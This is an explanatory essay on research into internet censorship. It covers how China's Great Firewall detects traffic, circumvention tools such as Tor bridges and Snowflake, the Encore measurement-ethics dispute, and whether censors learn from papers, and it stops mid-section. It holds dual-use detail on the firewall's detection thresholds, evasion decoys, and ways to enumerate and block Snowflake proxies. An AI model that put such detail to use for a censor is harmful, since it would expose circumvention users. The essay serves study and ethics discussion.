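# Publishing research on internet censorship when censors can read it, and what alignment researchers can learn from the practice

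## How censors block traffic, how tools get past them, and why publication is a dilemma

Internet censorship is the deliberate blocking or degrading of access to material online. Governments do it on networks they own, or order private internet providers to do it. *A Survey and Taxonomy of Internet Censorship Methods* (Master and Spafford, 2026) cites an earlier study that found 62 of 70 countries had used at least one method against their own citizens over a 20-year period. China's Great Firewall (GFW), which many researchers consider the most sophisticated system, is a national set of devices that inspect, forge and block internet traffic. Researchers call the operator of such a system the censor, whether it is a state body or a company working for one.

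A small research field measures these systems and builds software to get past them. Its members publish openly, so the engineers who maintain the Great Firewall can read their papers. A paper that explains why a tool stopped working may help the tool's developers repair it, but it may also help the censor break it again. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI models behave as their developers intend, have a related worry that a published technique might help a state make AI models conform. They can learn from more than a decade of cases in censorship research.

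### One request, four places to block it

When someone in Beijing types the name of a banned news site into a browser, the browser first asks the Domain Name System (DNS) for the numerical address of the site's server. By default this request is unencrypted, so a device on the path can read it and either discard it or send back a forged answer with a wrong address (DNS injection). Encrypted lookups exist, but Master and Spafford report that China, Iran and Kazakhstan have all targeted the servers that provide them.

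If the browser does get the right address, it tries to connect, and the censor can check the address against a list of forbidden ones. Such lists are easy to use but become outdated as sites move. They also block unrelated sites, because large hosting companies serve many sites from the same addresses.

Next the browser starts an encrypted session. Encryption hides the page, but the opening message normally carries the site's name in readable form, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI), because a server that hosts many sites has to know which one the visitor wants. A censor that reads a forbidden name there can forge a "reset" packet, which makes the two computers drop the connection, and the user may blame a bad connection. The GFW often keeps blocking connections from that user to that server for some minutes afterwards, which is called residual censorship. Engineers have tried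 encrypting the name too, but China responded to one early scheme by blocking every connection that used it. QUIC, a newer web protocol, encrypts even its opening packets, including the name. Zohaib, Zao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* that the GFW decrypts those packets at scale and began blocking QUIC connections to particular sites on April 7, 2024.

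Censors can also identify which program produced the traffic from the first bytes of a connection and the sizes and timing of its packets, even when they can't read its contents. Traffic from Tor, an anonymity network that many people use to evade censorship, was once recognizable because many of its packets were exactly 586 bytes. Khattak, Elahi and colleagues (2016) give this example in *SoK*, their survey of 73 circumvention systems.

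*Threat modeling and circumvention of Internet censorship* (Fifield, 2017) sorts all of these checks into detection by address and detection by content, and treats the censor as a classifier that makes mistakes. The censor lets some forbidden traffic through and blocks some harmless traffic. The field calls the harm the censor suffers from blocking harmless traffic collateral damage. China has never blocked the code-hosting site GitHub for more than a few days, though it carries circumvention software, and the usual explanation is that Chinese programmers cannot work without it. Circumvention depends on censors' reluctance to block harmless traffic, because a censor willing to cut every connection could stop any tool.

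### Proxies, bridges and probes

A circumvention tool avoids the checks by connecting to a proxy, an intermediary abroad that fetches the banned site for the user. The proxy needs an address that the censor has not blocked, and the connection to it has to hide the traffic's real destination. As Fifield points out, the censor then has to find and block the proxies too.

Shadowsocks, a proxy protocol widely used in China, encrypts every byte from the first packet onward. Designers of such fully encrypted protocols hope that censors will find nothing to match in traffic that has no recognisable header. Tor passes traffic through a chain of volunteer-run relays. The ordinary relays are publicly listed, so a censor can block them all. Users in censored countries can instead connect through bridges, which are volunteer-run entry servers that, according to the Tor Project, do not appear in the public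 list.

A hidden address is little use if the traffic still looks like Tor, so Tor adds replaceable disguises called pluggable transports. They differ in what they imitate:

- obfs4 makes the traffic look random, much as Shadowsocks does.
- meek makes it look like a visit to a site at a big cloud company. The readable part of the connection names a permitted site, and the real destination sits inside the encryption, a trick called domain fronting. RSF's *Tor bridges*, a guide for journalists from Reporters Without Borders, explains that blocking it would mean blocking a whole segment of the internet. It is also slow, and Google and Amazon have reconfigured their clouds to prevent the trick.
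- Snowflake makes the user appear to be placing a video call, in the words of the Tor Project's *What to do if access to Tor is blocked?* The traffic passes through one of more than 100,000 short-lived proxies, many of them browser extensions on volunteers' computers. A central server, the broker, pairs each user with a proxy.

Censors can also test a suspicious server by connecting to it and seeing how it answers, which is called active probing. Khattak and colleagues describe how an investigator named Wilde worked out the sequence in 2011. When a Tor user in China contacted an unlisted bridge, the GFW flagged the connection as possible Tor traffic. Computers at seemingly random Chinese addresses then tried to start a Tor connection with the same bridge. If it replied using the Tor protocol, the GFW blocked it. Active probing also worked against earlier versions of obfs, but an obfs4 bridge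 answers only a client that can prove it knows a secret particular to that bridge, so a censor that has found the address still learns very little by probing it.

### The people involved

University groups do much of the measurement work, including teams at Colorado Boulder, Massachusetts Amherst, Maryland and Stanford. They often publish with GFW Report, a group that studies the Great Firewall. Some contributors do not use their real names. A 2020 paper on the blocking of Shadowsocks, for example, lists its first three authors as Alice, Bob and Carol. The Tor Project maintains tools and takes part in research on them. Other developers maintain Shadowsocks, V2Ray, Outline, Lantern and Psiphon. Researchers, developers and users talk on Net4People, a forum hosted on GitHub.

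Many users in China instead buy access from "airports", underground businesses that sell proxy subscriptions and are probably so named because the Shadowsocks logo is a paper aeroplane. In *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,667 people who regularly bypass the GFW. They found that 55% used airports and 55% ran their own proxy, with respondents able to choose both. Airport-only customers paid a median of $2.80 a month.

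The sample came from circumvention circles. Between October 2024 and January 2025, nearly half of the respondents arrived through links first posted on Net4People, and most of the rest through X and Telegram. They were therefore engaged and probably rather technical users, so the percentages are weak evidence about the general public. The authors do not expect the recruitment to have favoured airports. This seems right, since readers of a technical forum are, if anything, more likely than most people to run their own server.

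Airports matter to the decision to publish for two reasons. More than half of the proxy nodes in the 35 airports that Habib and colleagues subscribed to ran Shadowsocks, so a finding about that protocol affects a large commercial market as well as hobbyists. Airport operators are also anonymous, because their business is illegal in China, so a researcher who finds a flaw in an airport's software has no established channel for reporting it.

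### Two harms that people confuse

Researchers often measure censorship by having a device inside the country request forbidden content. If the device belongs to an ordinary person, the request may be traceable to that person. The 2015 dispute over Encore, a system that made website visitors' browsers request possibly censored sites, was about this danger. The danger begins when the experiment runs, so withholding the paper afterwards does not remove it.

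Publication carries a separate danger that the censor will learn something and block more effectively. That would harm the tool's users, and even perfect consent forms would not protect them, because nearly all of them had no part in the experiment.

A recent study of Snowflake shows how little the remedies overlap. In *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System*, Chen, Bocovich and colleagues (2026) studied whether a censor posing as an ordinary user could collect the addresses of volunteers' proxies. To protect volunteers and users, they ran only two slow test clients against the live system, never completed a connection to a proxy, and stored scrambled fingerprints instead of the addresses themselves. They stopped months earlier than planned when an internet shutdown in Iran increased demand for Snowflake in June 2025.

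All of that made the experiment safer, but the authors acknowledge that publishing their description of the method could still reduce the effort a censor needs. They defend publication mainly on the grounds that the attack uses interfaces open to any client, so a capable state could have found it alone. Habib and colleagues also treat the risks of doing the research separately from the risks of publishing it. To protect the buyer, they bought their subscriptions with the credentials of someone who neither lives in China nor holds its citizenship. They justify publishing by arguing that Chinese authorities probably know far more about airports than the researchers do.

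Raw data can pose both dangers at once. A list of proxy addresses would expose the volunteers and give the censor a blocklist. Chen's team released only aggregates. But an ethics review that covers the participants doesn't settle whether to publish. That depends partly on whether censors learn from research papers. Leaked files from Geedge, a Chinese company that builds censorship systems, offer unusually direct evidence on this question.

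### What a paper can reveal

What a censor gains from a paper also depends on the kind of finding. A paper can explain how a censor works, show how a tool can be detected, or expose a way to attack the censor's own system.

*How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu, Sippe and colleagues, 2023) is the standard example of research that explains how a censor works. In November 2021, users in China reported that their Shadowsocks servers had stopped working. The firewall had begun blocking fully encrypted traffic in real time, without first probing the servers. The researchers sent specially built packets from rented servers in Beijing to servers in San Francisco and watched which connections failed. They tried each packet up to 25 times because the firewall blocked only about a quarter of the connections that met its criteria.

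The rules turned out to be crude. The GFW had no definition of encrypted traffic. It exempted whatever looked ordinary and treated the rest as fair game. Random data has, on average, four of the eight bits in each byte set to 1, so the GFW let a connection pass if the average in its first packet was 3.4 or lower, or 4.6 or higher. It also let a connection pass if that packet:

- began with six printable characters, such as letters or digits;
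- consisted of more than half printable characters;
- contained more than 20 printable characters in a row; or
- opened like one of two common web protocols, TLS or HTTP.

If applied to 1.7 billion connections on the University of Colorado's network, the inferred rules would have blocked about 0.6% of them, nearly all presumably innocent. The GFW blocked less innocent traffic in practice by monitoring only certain address ranges, mostly at data centres where people rent servers for proxies.

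Once developers knew the rules, they could get through by making the first six bytes of a connection printable. This is a workaround, an easy change that exploits a current gap and may stop working. Wu and colleagues called it a stopgap, since the censor could skip the first few bytes and test the rest. Such a change by the censor is an adaptation. The workaround reportedly still worked in February 2023, more than a year after tools adopted it. The blocking itself stopped on March 15, 2023, according to Wu's later slides on the study. A censor already knows its own rules, but it can learn from a paper that outsiders have found the gap and how they are using it.

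A censor stands to learn more from the Snowflake study, because the weakness is in Snowflake rather than in the censor's own system. Over 48 days, the two test clients collected more than 21,000 proxy addresses in almost 1,000 networks. A blocklist of these addresses would have covered about 80% of the proxies seen the next day and about 65% after a week, so a censor would have to keep collecting. Blocking whole networks looked more promising. Blocking the top 1% of the networks observed would cut off over 30% of the proxies and none of the 100 most popular websites, although it might disrupt gaming and file sharing. Findings like these help users only if the developers act on them. Chen and colleagues worked with Snowflake's maintainers on fixes before publishing, a practice known as coordinated disclosure, and some of that work was still under way when the paper came out.

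Decrypting the opening packets of a QUIC connection takes computing power, and Zohaib and colleagues showed that the GFW's blocking becomes less effective under even moderate traffic. They also showed that an attacker can make the GFW block traffic between computers unconnected to the attacker or to any banned site. Coordinated disclosure would ordinarily mean telling whoever can repair the flaw, which in this case is the censor. A repair could protect the bystanders but also strengthen China's firewall.

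## Deciding whether a measurement may be run: the Encore controversy

Researchers have to decide whether to run an experiment, and on whose computers, before they have a paper to publish or withhold. In the early 2010s, they usually recruited volunteers in the censored country, who installed measurement software and knew at least roughly what they were risking, but few people signed up. Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster, then at Georgia Tech, found a way to measure censorship without volunteers, and networking researchers soon argued over whether the two should have used it.

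### How Encore worked

In *Encore*, Burnett and Feamster (2015) described a system that used the browsers of ordinary web visitors as measuring stations. It exploited a small leak in browser security. A browser stops a page on one site from reading most of what another site sends back, since otherwise any page could read the visitor's email. But a page may display images stored elsewhere, and it can detect whether each image loaded. A test for blocking needs no more information than that. It ran as follows:

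1. The owner of a website adds one line of code to a page.
2. When a visitor opens the page, that line makes the browser fetch a short program from Encore's coordination server.
3. The program has the browser request a tiny image from a site that the visitor's government may block. A typical choice is the favicon, the icon that appears on a browser tab, and the program keeps it hidden.
4. If the image arrives, the browser registers a "load" event. If the censor intervenes, it registers an "error".
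5. The browser sends the outcome to a collection server, and the researchers infer the visitor's country from the IP address.

The visitor sees none of this without inspecting the page's source code.

In a preprint, Burnett and Feamster (2014) describe three further tests. The first loads a style sheet and checks whether it changed the look of a hidden element. The second loads a whole page in an invisible frame, then times how long one of that page's images takes to appear. If the page loaded, the browser has cached the image and shows it within tens of milliseconds, whereas a fresh download usually takes at least 50 milliseconds longer. The third loads a file as if it were a script, and works only in Chrome, which signals success for any file loaded this way.

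Encore was better at testing whole sites than single pages. Of 178 domains from a list of sites worth checking for censorship, it could test more than half, but it could test fewer than 10% of individual pages if visitors were to download no more than 100 kilobytes. It could also show only that something was unreachable, not how the censor had blocked it.

Encore's strength was the number of places it could measure from. At least 17 website owners installed its code, and between May 2014 and January 2015 it recorded 141,626 measurements from 88,260 IP addresses in 170 countries. At least 1,000 measurements came from each of China, India, the United Kingdom and Brazil, and more than 100 from each of Iran, Egypt, Pakistan, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. An earlier study of Iran had apparently used a single connection for two months, and one of Pakistan had used five networks.

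An image can fail to load for reasons other than censorship. When the authors had some visitors test sites that nobody was blocking, unreliable connections in India contributed to a false alarm rate of 5% for images. They therefore used a statistical test, which assumed that at least 70% of attempts would succeed without censorship. If *x* of *n* attempts from a country succeeded, they calculated the probability of *x* or fewer successes under that assumption, Pr[Binomial(*n*, 0.7) ≤ *x*]. They inferred that the country was filtering a site if this probability was 0.05 or less there and the site passed the same test elsewhere. With 20 attempts, 10 successes would count as filtering (a probability of about 0.048) and 11 would not. Uncensored connections usually succeed far more than 70% of the time, so the test is more likely to miss censorship than to report it falsely.

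The test detected that YouTube was blocked in Pakistan, Iran and China, and that Twitter and Facebook were blocked in China and Iran. People who followed the subject already knew this, and the authors presented the results as a check that the method worked. By then they were testing only those three sites, because of what had happened the year before.

### From 300 addresses to three sites

Burnett and Feamster's paper includes a timeline of the project. Collection began between March 13 and March 24, 2014 (they had lost the data that would give the exact day), with a list of over 300 web addresses from Herdict, a Harvard project that gathers reports of blocked sites. The list included large services such as Twitter, but also human rights and press freedom groups, whose sites censors are likely to target.

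On March 18 the authors began discussing the ethics of the project with a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. According to *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, the researcher was Ben Zevenbergen, then a graduate student, who had contacted them. He worried that people in some countries could be at risk if their computers tried to visit sensitive sites, and that these people had not agreed to take part.

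On April 2 the team cut the list to favicons because, according to the timeline, they were collecting too little data per address. On May 5 they restricted Encore to favicons on a few sites, and this time the timeline lists ethical concern as the reason. Browsers contact those sites (Facebook, YouTube and Twitter) all the time anyway, because so many pages carry a "like" button or an embedded video. For six or seven weeks before the May 5 restriction, visitors' browsers had been working from a much riskier list.

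Two days after the restriction, on May 7, the authors submitted a paper to the Internet Measurement Conference (IMC) with results from the original March list. IMC rejected it in July, mainly on ethical grounds. They submitted to another conference, NSDI, on September 25 with results from the April list, and to SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, on January 30, 2015 with results from the May list. Each submission used safer measurements than the one before, but leaving the March measurements out of the final paper did not protect the people whose browsers had already made them.

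### Two review boards that declined to review

American universities have institutional review boards (IRBs) that approve research on human subjects. They apply a federal regulation, the Common Rule, which defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. Before the launch, the authors talked informally with Georgia Tech's board and concluded that Encore fell outside this definition. After IMC's sceptical response, Feamster asked for an authoritative answer. The *Ethical-Response Survey Report* (Schechter and Bravo-Lillo, 2014) reproduces the reply of September 17, in which a university official confirmed that the project "doesn't meet the definition of a human subject" and asked him to delete the reference to the IRB from Encore's information page. Feamster then moved to Princeton,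 whose board came to the same conclusion on February 6, 2015, after SIGCOMM's chairs had asked for a review.

The boards had a reasonable case based on the wording of the rule. Encore gathered facts about networks, and it did not matter to the researchers who the visitors were. In *No Encore for Encore?*, Narayanan and Zevenbergen tried a test that another scholar had proposed for computer security research, which an experiment passes if it would still be useful with data generated by a random process instead of a human. Encore would pass easily, because robots that opened web pages at random would have served it as well as people, and in some ways better.

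But Encore could still expose people to arrest. The Common Rule applies according to whom the researcher is studying, and the danger in Encore was that the censor might study people as a result. Narayanan and Zevenbergen suspect that the rule's drafters never anticipated an experiment that causes someone else to collect data about a person. They point to the Menlo Report, a 2012 adaptation of research ethics to computing, which suggests thinking in terms of "human-harming research" rather than human-subjects research.

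IMC rejected a second paper on ethical grounds the same year. To find holes in the Great Firewall, Roya Ensafi and her co-authors had sent packets that tricked randomly chosen computers in China into replying to Tor servers. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo observe that this experiment would have given the same result if humanity had vanished the moment it began. Yet the Chinese authorities might have concluded that the computers' owners were trying to use Tor. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo wanted people with no stake in a study to review any research that could harm humans, whoever its formal subjects were. They added that conference committees could not provide this review alone, since the harm is likely to have happened by the time a paper reaches them.

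### What the SIGCOMM committee wrote

SIGCOMM accepted the Encore paper after a heated debate and printed a statement from its programme committee above the abstract. According to *Bit by Bit*, the conference had never done this before. (The committee of a security conference, NDSS, later published reservations about Wallbleed, a study of a flaw in the Great Firewall.)

The committee praised the technical work but did not endorse the technique or the experiments. It called the paper controversial and attributed much of the controversy to the field's lack of accepted guidelines. Under its submission rules, it would have rejected the paper without review if the authors had not engaged with their review boards, or if the boards had found the research unethical. The committee noted that the authors had engaged with their boards, which "did not flag the research as unethical". It proposed, as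 a core principle for future guidelines, that researchers should not expose users to "an appreciable risk of substantial harm" without informed consent.

The sentence about the boards is accurate, but it relies heavily on two refusals, and neither board had assessed the danger to anyone. A board that declares a project outside its remit cannot flag it, so Encore passed the rule meant to screen out unethical work because it fell outside the definition of what the boards review.

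The committee did not find that Encore had broken the proposed principle or that any visitor had come to harm, and it did not call for consent in every measurement. The principle applies only where a risk is "appreciable" and the possible harm "substantial", and the committee did not decide whether a hidden request for Facebook's icon from a laptop in Tehran meets either condition.

Narayanan and Zevenbergen summarise three objections from the committee's public review, all about the visitors. The committee held that requests that load advertising trackers at least notionally reflect what the user wanted, while Encore's requests do not. It also objected that users who download from censored addresses might face repercussions in countries without due process, and that most people for whom censorship is an issue would probably have refused to take part. Censors' use of the research was not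 at issue, since the finding that Iran blocks YouTube did not help Iran.

### Would asking have made visitors safer?

Burnett and Feamster did not regard the lack of consent as an oversight. They thought asking would be impractical and could even be harmful.

The practical argument against a full explanation is that someone who had come to read a professor's home page would first need a lesson, in any of dozens of languages, on how browsers request content from other sites. Most would leave, and researchers would be back to relying on activists who put themselves in danger. This is convincing, but there were options between a full explanation and none. Encore's own website had a line at the bottom about the measurements visitors had performed, with a link to opt out. The project advised other site owners that they probably had no duty to tell anyone, though its installation instructions explained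 how to. Narayanan and Zevenbergen suggested more prominent notices, like the cookie banners on European sites, and requiring every participating site to display one.

The more interesting argument is that asking for consent removes deniability. Someone whose browser made the request unprompted can truthfully tell the police that they knew nothing about it, and can add that browsers full of trackers and malware do such things constantly. They lose that defence if they have clicked "I agree" to a censorship test. Feamster and Ensafi, whose two papers IMC had rejected, developed this argument with Ben Jones and two other colleagues in *Ethical concerns for censorship measurement* (2015). According to Lantern, whose online library summarises research on censorship, they added that the request for consent may itself draw attention to the participant.

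But an excuse protects people only if the authorities accept it. Narayanan and Zevenbergen doubt that deniability is enough where there are no independent courts. Jones and his co-authors concede elsewhere in their paper that officials may have their own motives when reading network logs, or may lack the technical knowledge to tell a measurement from a deliberate visit. Officials who would misread the logs are unlikely to recognize that an unwitting visitor is innocent.

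Asking for consent changes the risk to those who agree, but it also lets everyone else refuse. Suppose an unwitting visitor runs a risk *q* of harm, a consenting one runs a higher risk *r*, and a fraction *a* of visitors consent. Among *N* visitors, the expected number harmed is *Nq* if Encore doesn't ask and *aNr* if it does, so asking reduces the expected harm whenever *a* is smaller than *q*/*r*. If one visitor in a hundred agreed, asking would have to make participation more than a hundred times as dangerous before the total went up. This assumes that seeing the question is harmless, which may be wrong on a monitored connection. Asking would still raise the risk per measurement, so the authors' argument holds if the number of measurements is fixed in advance, but Encore could have collected fewer than the 141,626 it did.

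Burnett and Feamster also argued that measurements like theirs become less risky as they spread, because an unusual request then no longer singles anyone out. That may eventually be true, but it does little for the first participants, who take the risk before such requests are common, and a few thousand requests from China are too few to make them common. Narayanan and Zevenbergen raise the possibility that a censor faced with a flood of such requests would cut off connections altogether.

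Nobody knew how large the risk was. Roger Dingledine, who led the Tor Project, had said that there was little reprisal against people who only read forbidden material, and Schechter and Bravo-Lillo knew of no case of China punishing someone for contacting Tor. But states do sometimes use browsing records against people. Narayanan and Zevenbergen recall that the US National Security Agency monitored visits to pornographic sites as part of a plan to discredit people it regarded as radicalisers. Neither the committee nor the critics pointed to an Encore visitor who had suffered, but no one could have followed up 88,260 addresses to check.

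Narayanan and Zevenbergen were fairly lenient overall. They found significant benefits, harms that the researchers could mitigate, and too little transparency. They accepted that a request for Facebook might not stand out in a visitor's traffic, but thought that repeated requests for a banned religious site would look quite different. They were less persuaded by the comparison with advertisers, arguing that online trackers already flout users' expectations and that if scholars cite the trackers' conduct to justify their own, the result is an "ethical race to the bottom".

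The May version of Encore probably satisfies the committee's principle, since the extra request adds so little to what browsers already do. The March version is much harder to defend, because its list included the kinds of sites a government might want to know its citizens were reading, and the authors wrote that they did not understand the risks.

### What the public thought

In September 2014, Schechter and Bravo-Lillo described twelve experiments to people outside the field, some of them workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and others arriving for jury service in Seattle. They asked whether respondents would want someone they cared about to be included in each experiment, and whether the researchers should be allowed to proceed. To calibrate the answers, they added a harmless study about favourite colours and a notorious one from 1976 in which researchers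 secretly watched men at urinals.

| Experiment | Would not want someone they cared about included (online / jurors) | Would not allow it (online / jurors) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours | 5% / 6% | 3% / 13% |
| Facebook's manipulation of users' news feeds to study mood | 52% / 56% | 46% / 59% |
| Encore | 72% / 66% | 52% / 50% |
| Tricking Chinese computers into contacting Tor | 73% / 69% | 54% / 50% |
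| Secret observation at urinals | 69% / 72% | 63% / 69% |

Burnett and Feamster objected that the survey left out the ordinary risks of browsing, the benefits of the research and the safer ways of running it. Their objection has merit. The survey's description did warn that a government might think visitors were deliberately seeking censored content, but it mentioned only "potentially-censored websites" and gave no indication that the list had shrunk to three well-known sites. Burnett and Feamster also overstated the result, to their own disadvantage, by writing that most people thought unconstrained use of Encore would be highly unethical. Opinion was almost evenly split, as 51 of the 99 online respondents and 16 of the 32 jurors would have forbidden it.

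The gap between the answers to the two questions may matter more than either figure. At least 20 of the 99 online respondents were willing to let the experiment go ahead but wanted someone they cared about kept out of it. Informed consent gives people that option. However, the survey is weak evidence of what Iranian or Chinese visitors would have wanted, because all the respondents were in the United States and fewer than a third of the jurors who took a questionnaire returned it.

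### Volunteers are not a safe alternative

Ensafi argued against going back to volunteers in a December 2014 message to the mailing list of the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a Tor project whose volunteers run censorship tests on their own connections. She wrote that a government might treat someone who runs a device for foreign researchers as a spy. She preferred to spread the measurements across a whole country, using techniques that infer blocking from the behaviour of machines without their owners doing anything. To reduce the danger to those owners, she was working on using routers instead of people's computers.

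In *On the ethics of soliciting measurements and informed consent*, OONI's Arturo Filastò (2015) welcomed the idea as a supplement but argued that only a test from the user's own connection fully reproduces what the user experiences. He added that OONI also wanted to identify the filtering equipment, which indirect scans would do less accurately. He saw a slight advantage in having no university review board to satisfy, since OONI answered only to its users.

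Joss Wright, a researcher who had published on the ethics of such measurements, responded to that remark. Wright (2015) called the lack of independent oversight "deeply worrying", because people who believe they are doing good are poor judges of the risks they impose on others. He also thought OONI had its priorities in the wrong order. He wrote that some measurements are impossible without endangering users, and that researchers sometimes have to accept less accurate data.

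In *Can censorship measurements be safe(r)?*, published that November, Jones and Feamster (2015) looked for measurement techniques that would reduce the danger to volunteers who *had* consented. They admitted that no design was likely to remove that danger, so researchers still have most of the work of protecting volunteers to do after the consent forms are signed.

### What changed afterwards

SIGCOMM held a one-day ethics workshop alongside its 2015 conference. Zevenbergen (2015) reported in *Ethics in Networked Systems Research* that the workshop's 55 participants, who included lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, mainly wanted repeated dialogue between researchers and reviewers instead of a single verdict. They advised researchers who struggled to obtain consent to focus on reducing the risk to users. For work on foreign countries, they suggested running a few trial probes and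 then consulting people who knew the place, such as anthropologists or local organisations, before going further.

The Tor Project created more durable safeguards. Its draft guidelines, *Ethical Tor Research*, warned that if people would object to a study once they knew about it, the researcher is probably doing something dubious. Encore fails that test if the SIGCOMM committee guessed correctly that users would object. In April 2016, Dingledine added the first page for a Tor Research Safety Board to the project's website (Dingledine, 2016).

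The Tor Research Safety Board is a group of researchers who advise on plans to study Tor, ideally before the work starts. It asks applicants what they hope to learn and why that is useful, what they will do and collect, what risks this creates and how they will handle them, and why the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Under its guidelines, researchers should use a test network where possible, attack only their own traffic, collect no more data than they need, and collect only data that would be safe to make public. The last guideline also helps when researchers later decide whether to publish, because a leak of such data would expose nobody.

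This arrangement fixes two of the faults that Encore exposed, because the advisers understand the technology and can look at a plan without first asking whether it involves human subjects. It has less power than a review board, however. The advice is voluntary, the board covers only Tor, and its members chose the word "safety" over "ethics" because they wanted a narrower task. Researchers still have a practical reason to consult the board. The operators who oversee the Tor network remove relays that behave suspiciously, but they are likely to leave an experiment running if they know its purpose.

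The board's public list has nine cases from 2016 and 2017, five of them still anonymised or under review. The first case concerned whether users could reach the bridges built into Tor's browser. Tor's developers have also used the process. Philipp (2019), a member of Tor's anti-censorship team, drafted a submission about data the team planned to collect.

Practice has changed less elsewhere. For *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement*, Amin, Athar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 of the 26 researchers in one European group, only a few of whom worked on censorship. The interviewees called consent unrealistic at internet scale. One had scanned the entire internet and estimated that contacting the administrators of some 60,000 networks would have taken years. The interviewees instead limited harm by testing in a laboratory first, sending probes slowly and giving contact details so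 that network operators could complain. Many thought that review boards lacked the technical knowledge to spot hidden risks and often approved projects without fully understanding them.

Leading conferences increasingly require each paper to include an ethics section, which at least makes authors explain their reasoning. Amin and colleagues' interviewees learned more from these sections and from their supervisors than from formal guidelines, but found many of the sections inconsistent or written for show. The field's attempt at common guidance, *Considerations for Performing Safe Measurement on the Internet* (Learmonth, Knodel and Grover, 2026), was still a draft in January 2026, in its fifteenth version.

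Some recent studies largely avoid the consent problem by not using strangers' computers. Wu and colleagues rented servers, and Chen and colleagues used their own test clients. Keeping strangers' computers out protects bystanders better than any notice on a web page could, but it limits what researchers can see. Censorship on home and mobile connections can differ from censorship on the networks where researchers can easily get a machine, and Ensafi's team found such a difference between China's education network and its other providers. A study that relies on rented servers may therefore miss blocking that people face at home, a kind of loss that Wright thought researchers should sometimes accept.

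## Estimating whether the censor will learn from the paper

Rented servers and test clients can make an experiment safe for bystanders, but the censor might still use the result. A paper harms a tool's users only if someone who works for the censor reads it, engineers turn it into a change in the filtering software, the change reaches the devices that inspect live traffic, and connections then fail that would otherwise have worked. Proof that one of these steps happened doesn't prove that the next one did. Until 2025 outsiders could observe little except the end of this process, so they compared the dates of papers with the dates of changes in the firewall. They can now also see the beginning of the process in the leaked Geedge files.

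### Evasion methods that stopped working

*Towards Illuminating a Censorship Monitor's Model to Facilitate Evasion*, an August 2013 workshop paper by Khattak, Javed and colleagues, described a family of tricks for confusing the Great Firewall. The firewall works on a copy of the traffic. A forbidden word may be split between two packets, so the firewall has to put the packets back in order to find it. To do this, it records which numbered byte should come next in each connection.

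A user can make that record differ from the real connection by sending a decoy, a packet that the firewall processes but the website ignores or never receives. The user might give the decoy a lifetime so short that it expires between the firewall and the website, or a wrong checksum (an error-detecting code that websites verify and the GFW did not). The decoy can falsely signal that the connection is opening, with the wrong sequence numbers, or that it is closing. It can also fill a place in the sequence with junk data.

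In *Your State is Not Mine* (2017), Wang, Cao and colleagues tested whether such tricks still worked. In April and May 2017 they requested 77 websites from 11 machines in nine Chinese cities, with a forbidden word in each request, and repeated every test 50 times. If the GFW reset the connection, the decoy had failed. If they received neither a page nor a reset, some other equipment on the route had probably interfered.

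| Decoy | Page arrived | GFW reset the connection | No reply at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 96.8% | 0.4% |
| False opening, short lifetime | 6.9% | 88.9% | 4.2% |
| False closing, short lifetime | 11.1% | 87.9% | 1.0% |
| False reset, short lifetime | 73.2% | 23.6% | 3.2% |
| Junk data in order, short lifetime | 90.6% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| Junk data out of order, in fragments | 1.6% | 43.6% | 54.8% |

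Seven of the fourteen variants that Wang and colleagues tried got through more than 60% of the time, so their results are more mixed than their conclusion that most existing methods no longer worked well. The false opening and the false closing had clearly stopped working against the firewall. Harmless requests sent with the same decoys reached the website 95% and 99% of the time, which rules out network problems as the cause. Network problems did cause much of the failure in the last row. Harmless requests sent in fragments failed 55% of the time, and the cloud company that hosted six of the eleven machines was discarding the fragments.

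The team then worked out how the firewall had changed. Earlier research had found that it used the numbering in the first opening packet. Now, if a connection had more than one opening packet, the firewall took its numbering from a later packet, such as the next data the user sent. The team designed new decoys around this behaviour. From inside China, the decoys succeeded about 95% of the time, and the firewall reset only about 1% of connections. Those results are good evidence that the team had understood the new firewall, but they don't explain why its operators had changed it.

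The 2013 paper may have prompted the change, but so may routine maintenance. The firewall had also begun to create a record when it saw a website's answer to an opening packet, even if it had missed the opening packet itself. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was meant to cope with lost packets, which any engineer running such a system would want to do. It is also unclear how much had changed, because the 2013 tests used a single client and server. The 2017 team found two types of GFW device that sometimes worked separately, so some of the resistant equipment may already have been in place on other routes in 2013.

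The GFW still had one flaw, which was that it accepted packets with wrong checksums. Engineers working through the published evasion methods would have found this early, but they may have decided that checking every packet wasn't worth the processing time. The case therefore shows that a published method can stop working within four years, but it is weak evidence that publication was the cause.

### Changes that came before the report

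Sometimes the dates rule out learning. In August 2020, a group that included GFW Report and researchers at the University of Maryland published an account of China's blocking of Encrypted SNI (ESNI), the early scheme for hiding a site's name, with ways around the blocking. Their report described a change that the censor had already made. The blocking began in July 2020, according to Lantern's (2026) summary of an internal survey from the MESA Lab, a Chinese research group that helps build the firewall.

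The ESNI report could still be a case of learning if the GFW later closed the routes it described, and did so sooner than it would have anyway. A change in the blocking after August 2020 isn't enough to show this, since a new filter is likely to need adjustment in its first months whether or not anyone writes about it. The same survey also noted in June 2024 that the GFW was not blocking ECH, the successor to ESNI. The design of ECH was public, so publication evidently did not lead the censor to block it at once.

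The GFW's operators also fixed Wallbleed before the paper about it appeared in 2025. Sheffey recounts in *A Tale of Two Leaks* that they patched the flaw in stages between September 2023 and March 2024.

### The rule for random-looking traffic

The blocking of fully encrypted traffic that began in November 2021 is evidence both for and against the censor learning from papers. The firewall counts the set bits in a connection's first packet, and the connection may be blocked if the average is between 3.4 and 4.6 per byte. For example, a packet consisting of the hexadecimal bytes 49, fa, e3, 91, 5c and 83 has 3, 6, 5, 3, 4 and 3 set bits, an average of 4.0, so the connection may be blocked. The bytes 00, 01, 02, 03, 04 and 05 have only seven set bits, an average of about 1.2, and the firewall lets them through.

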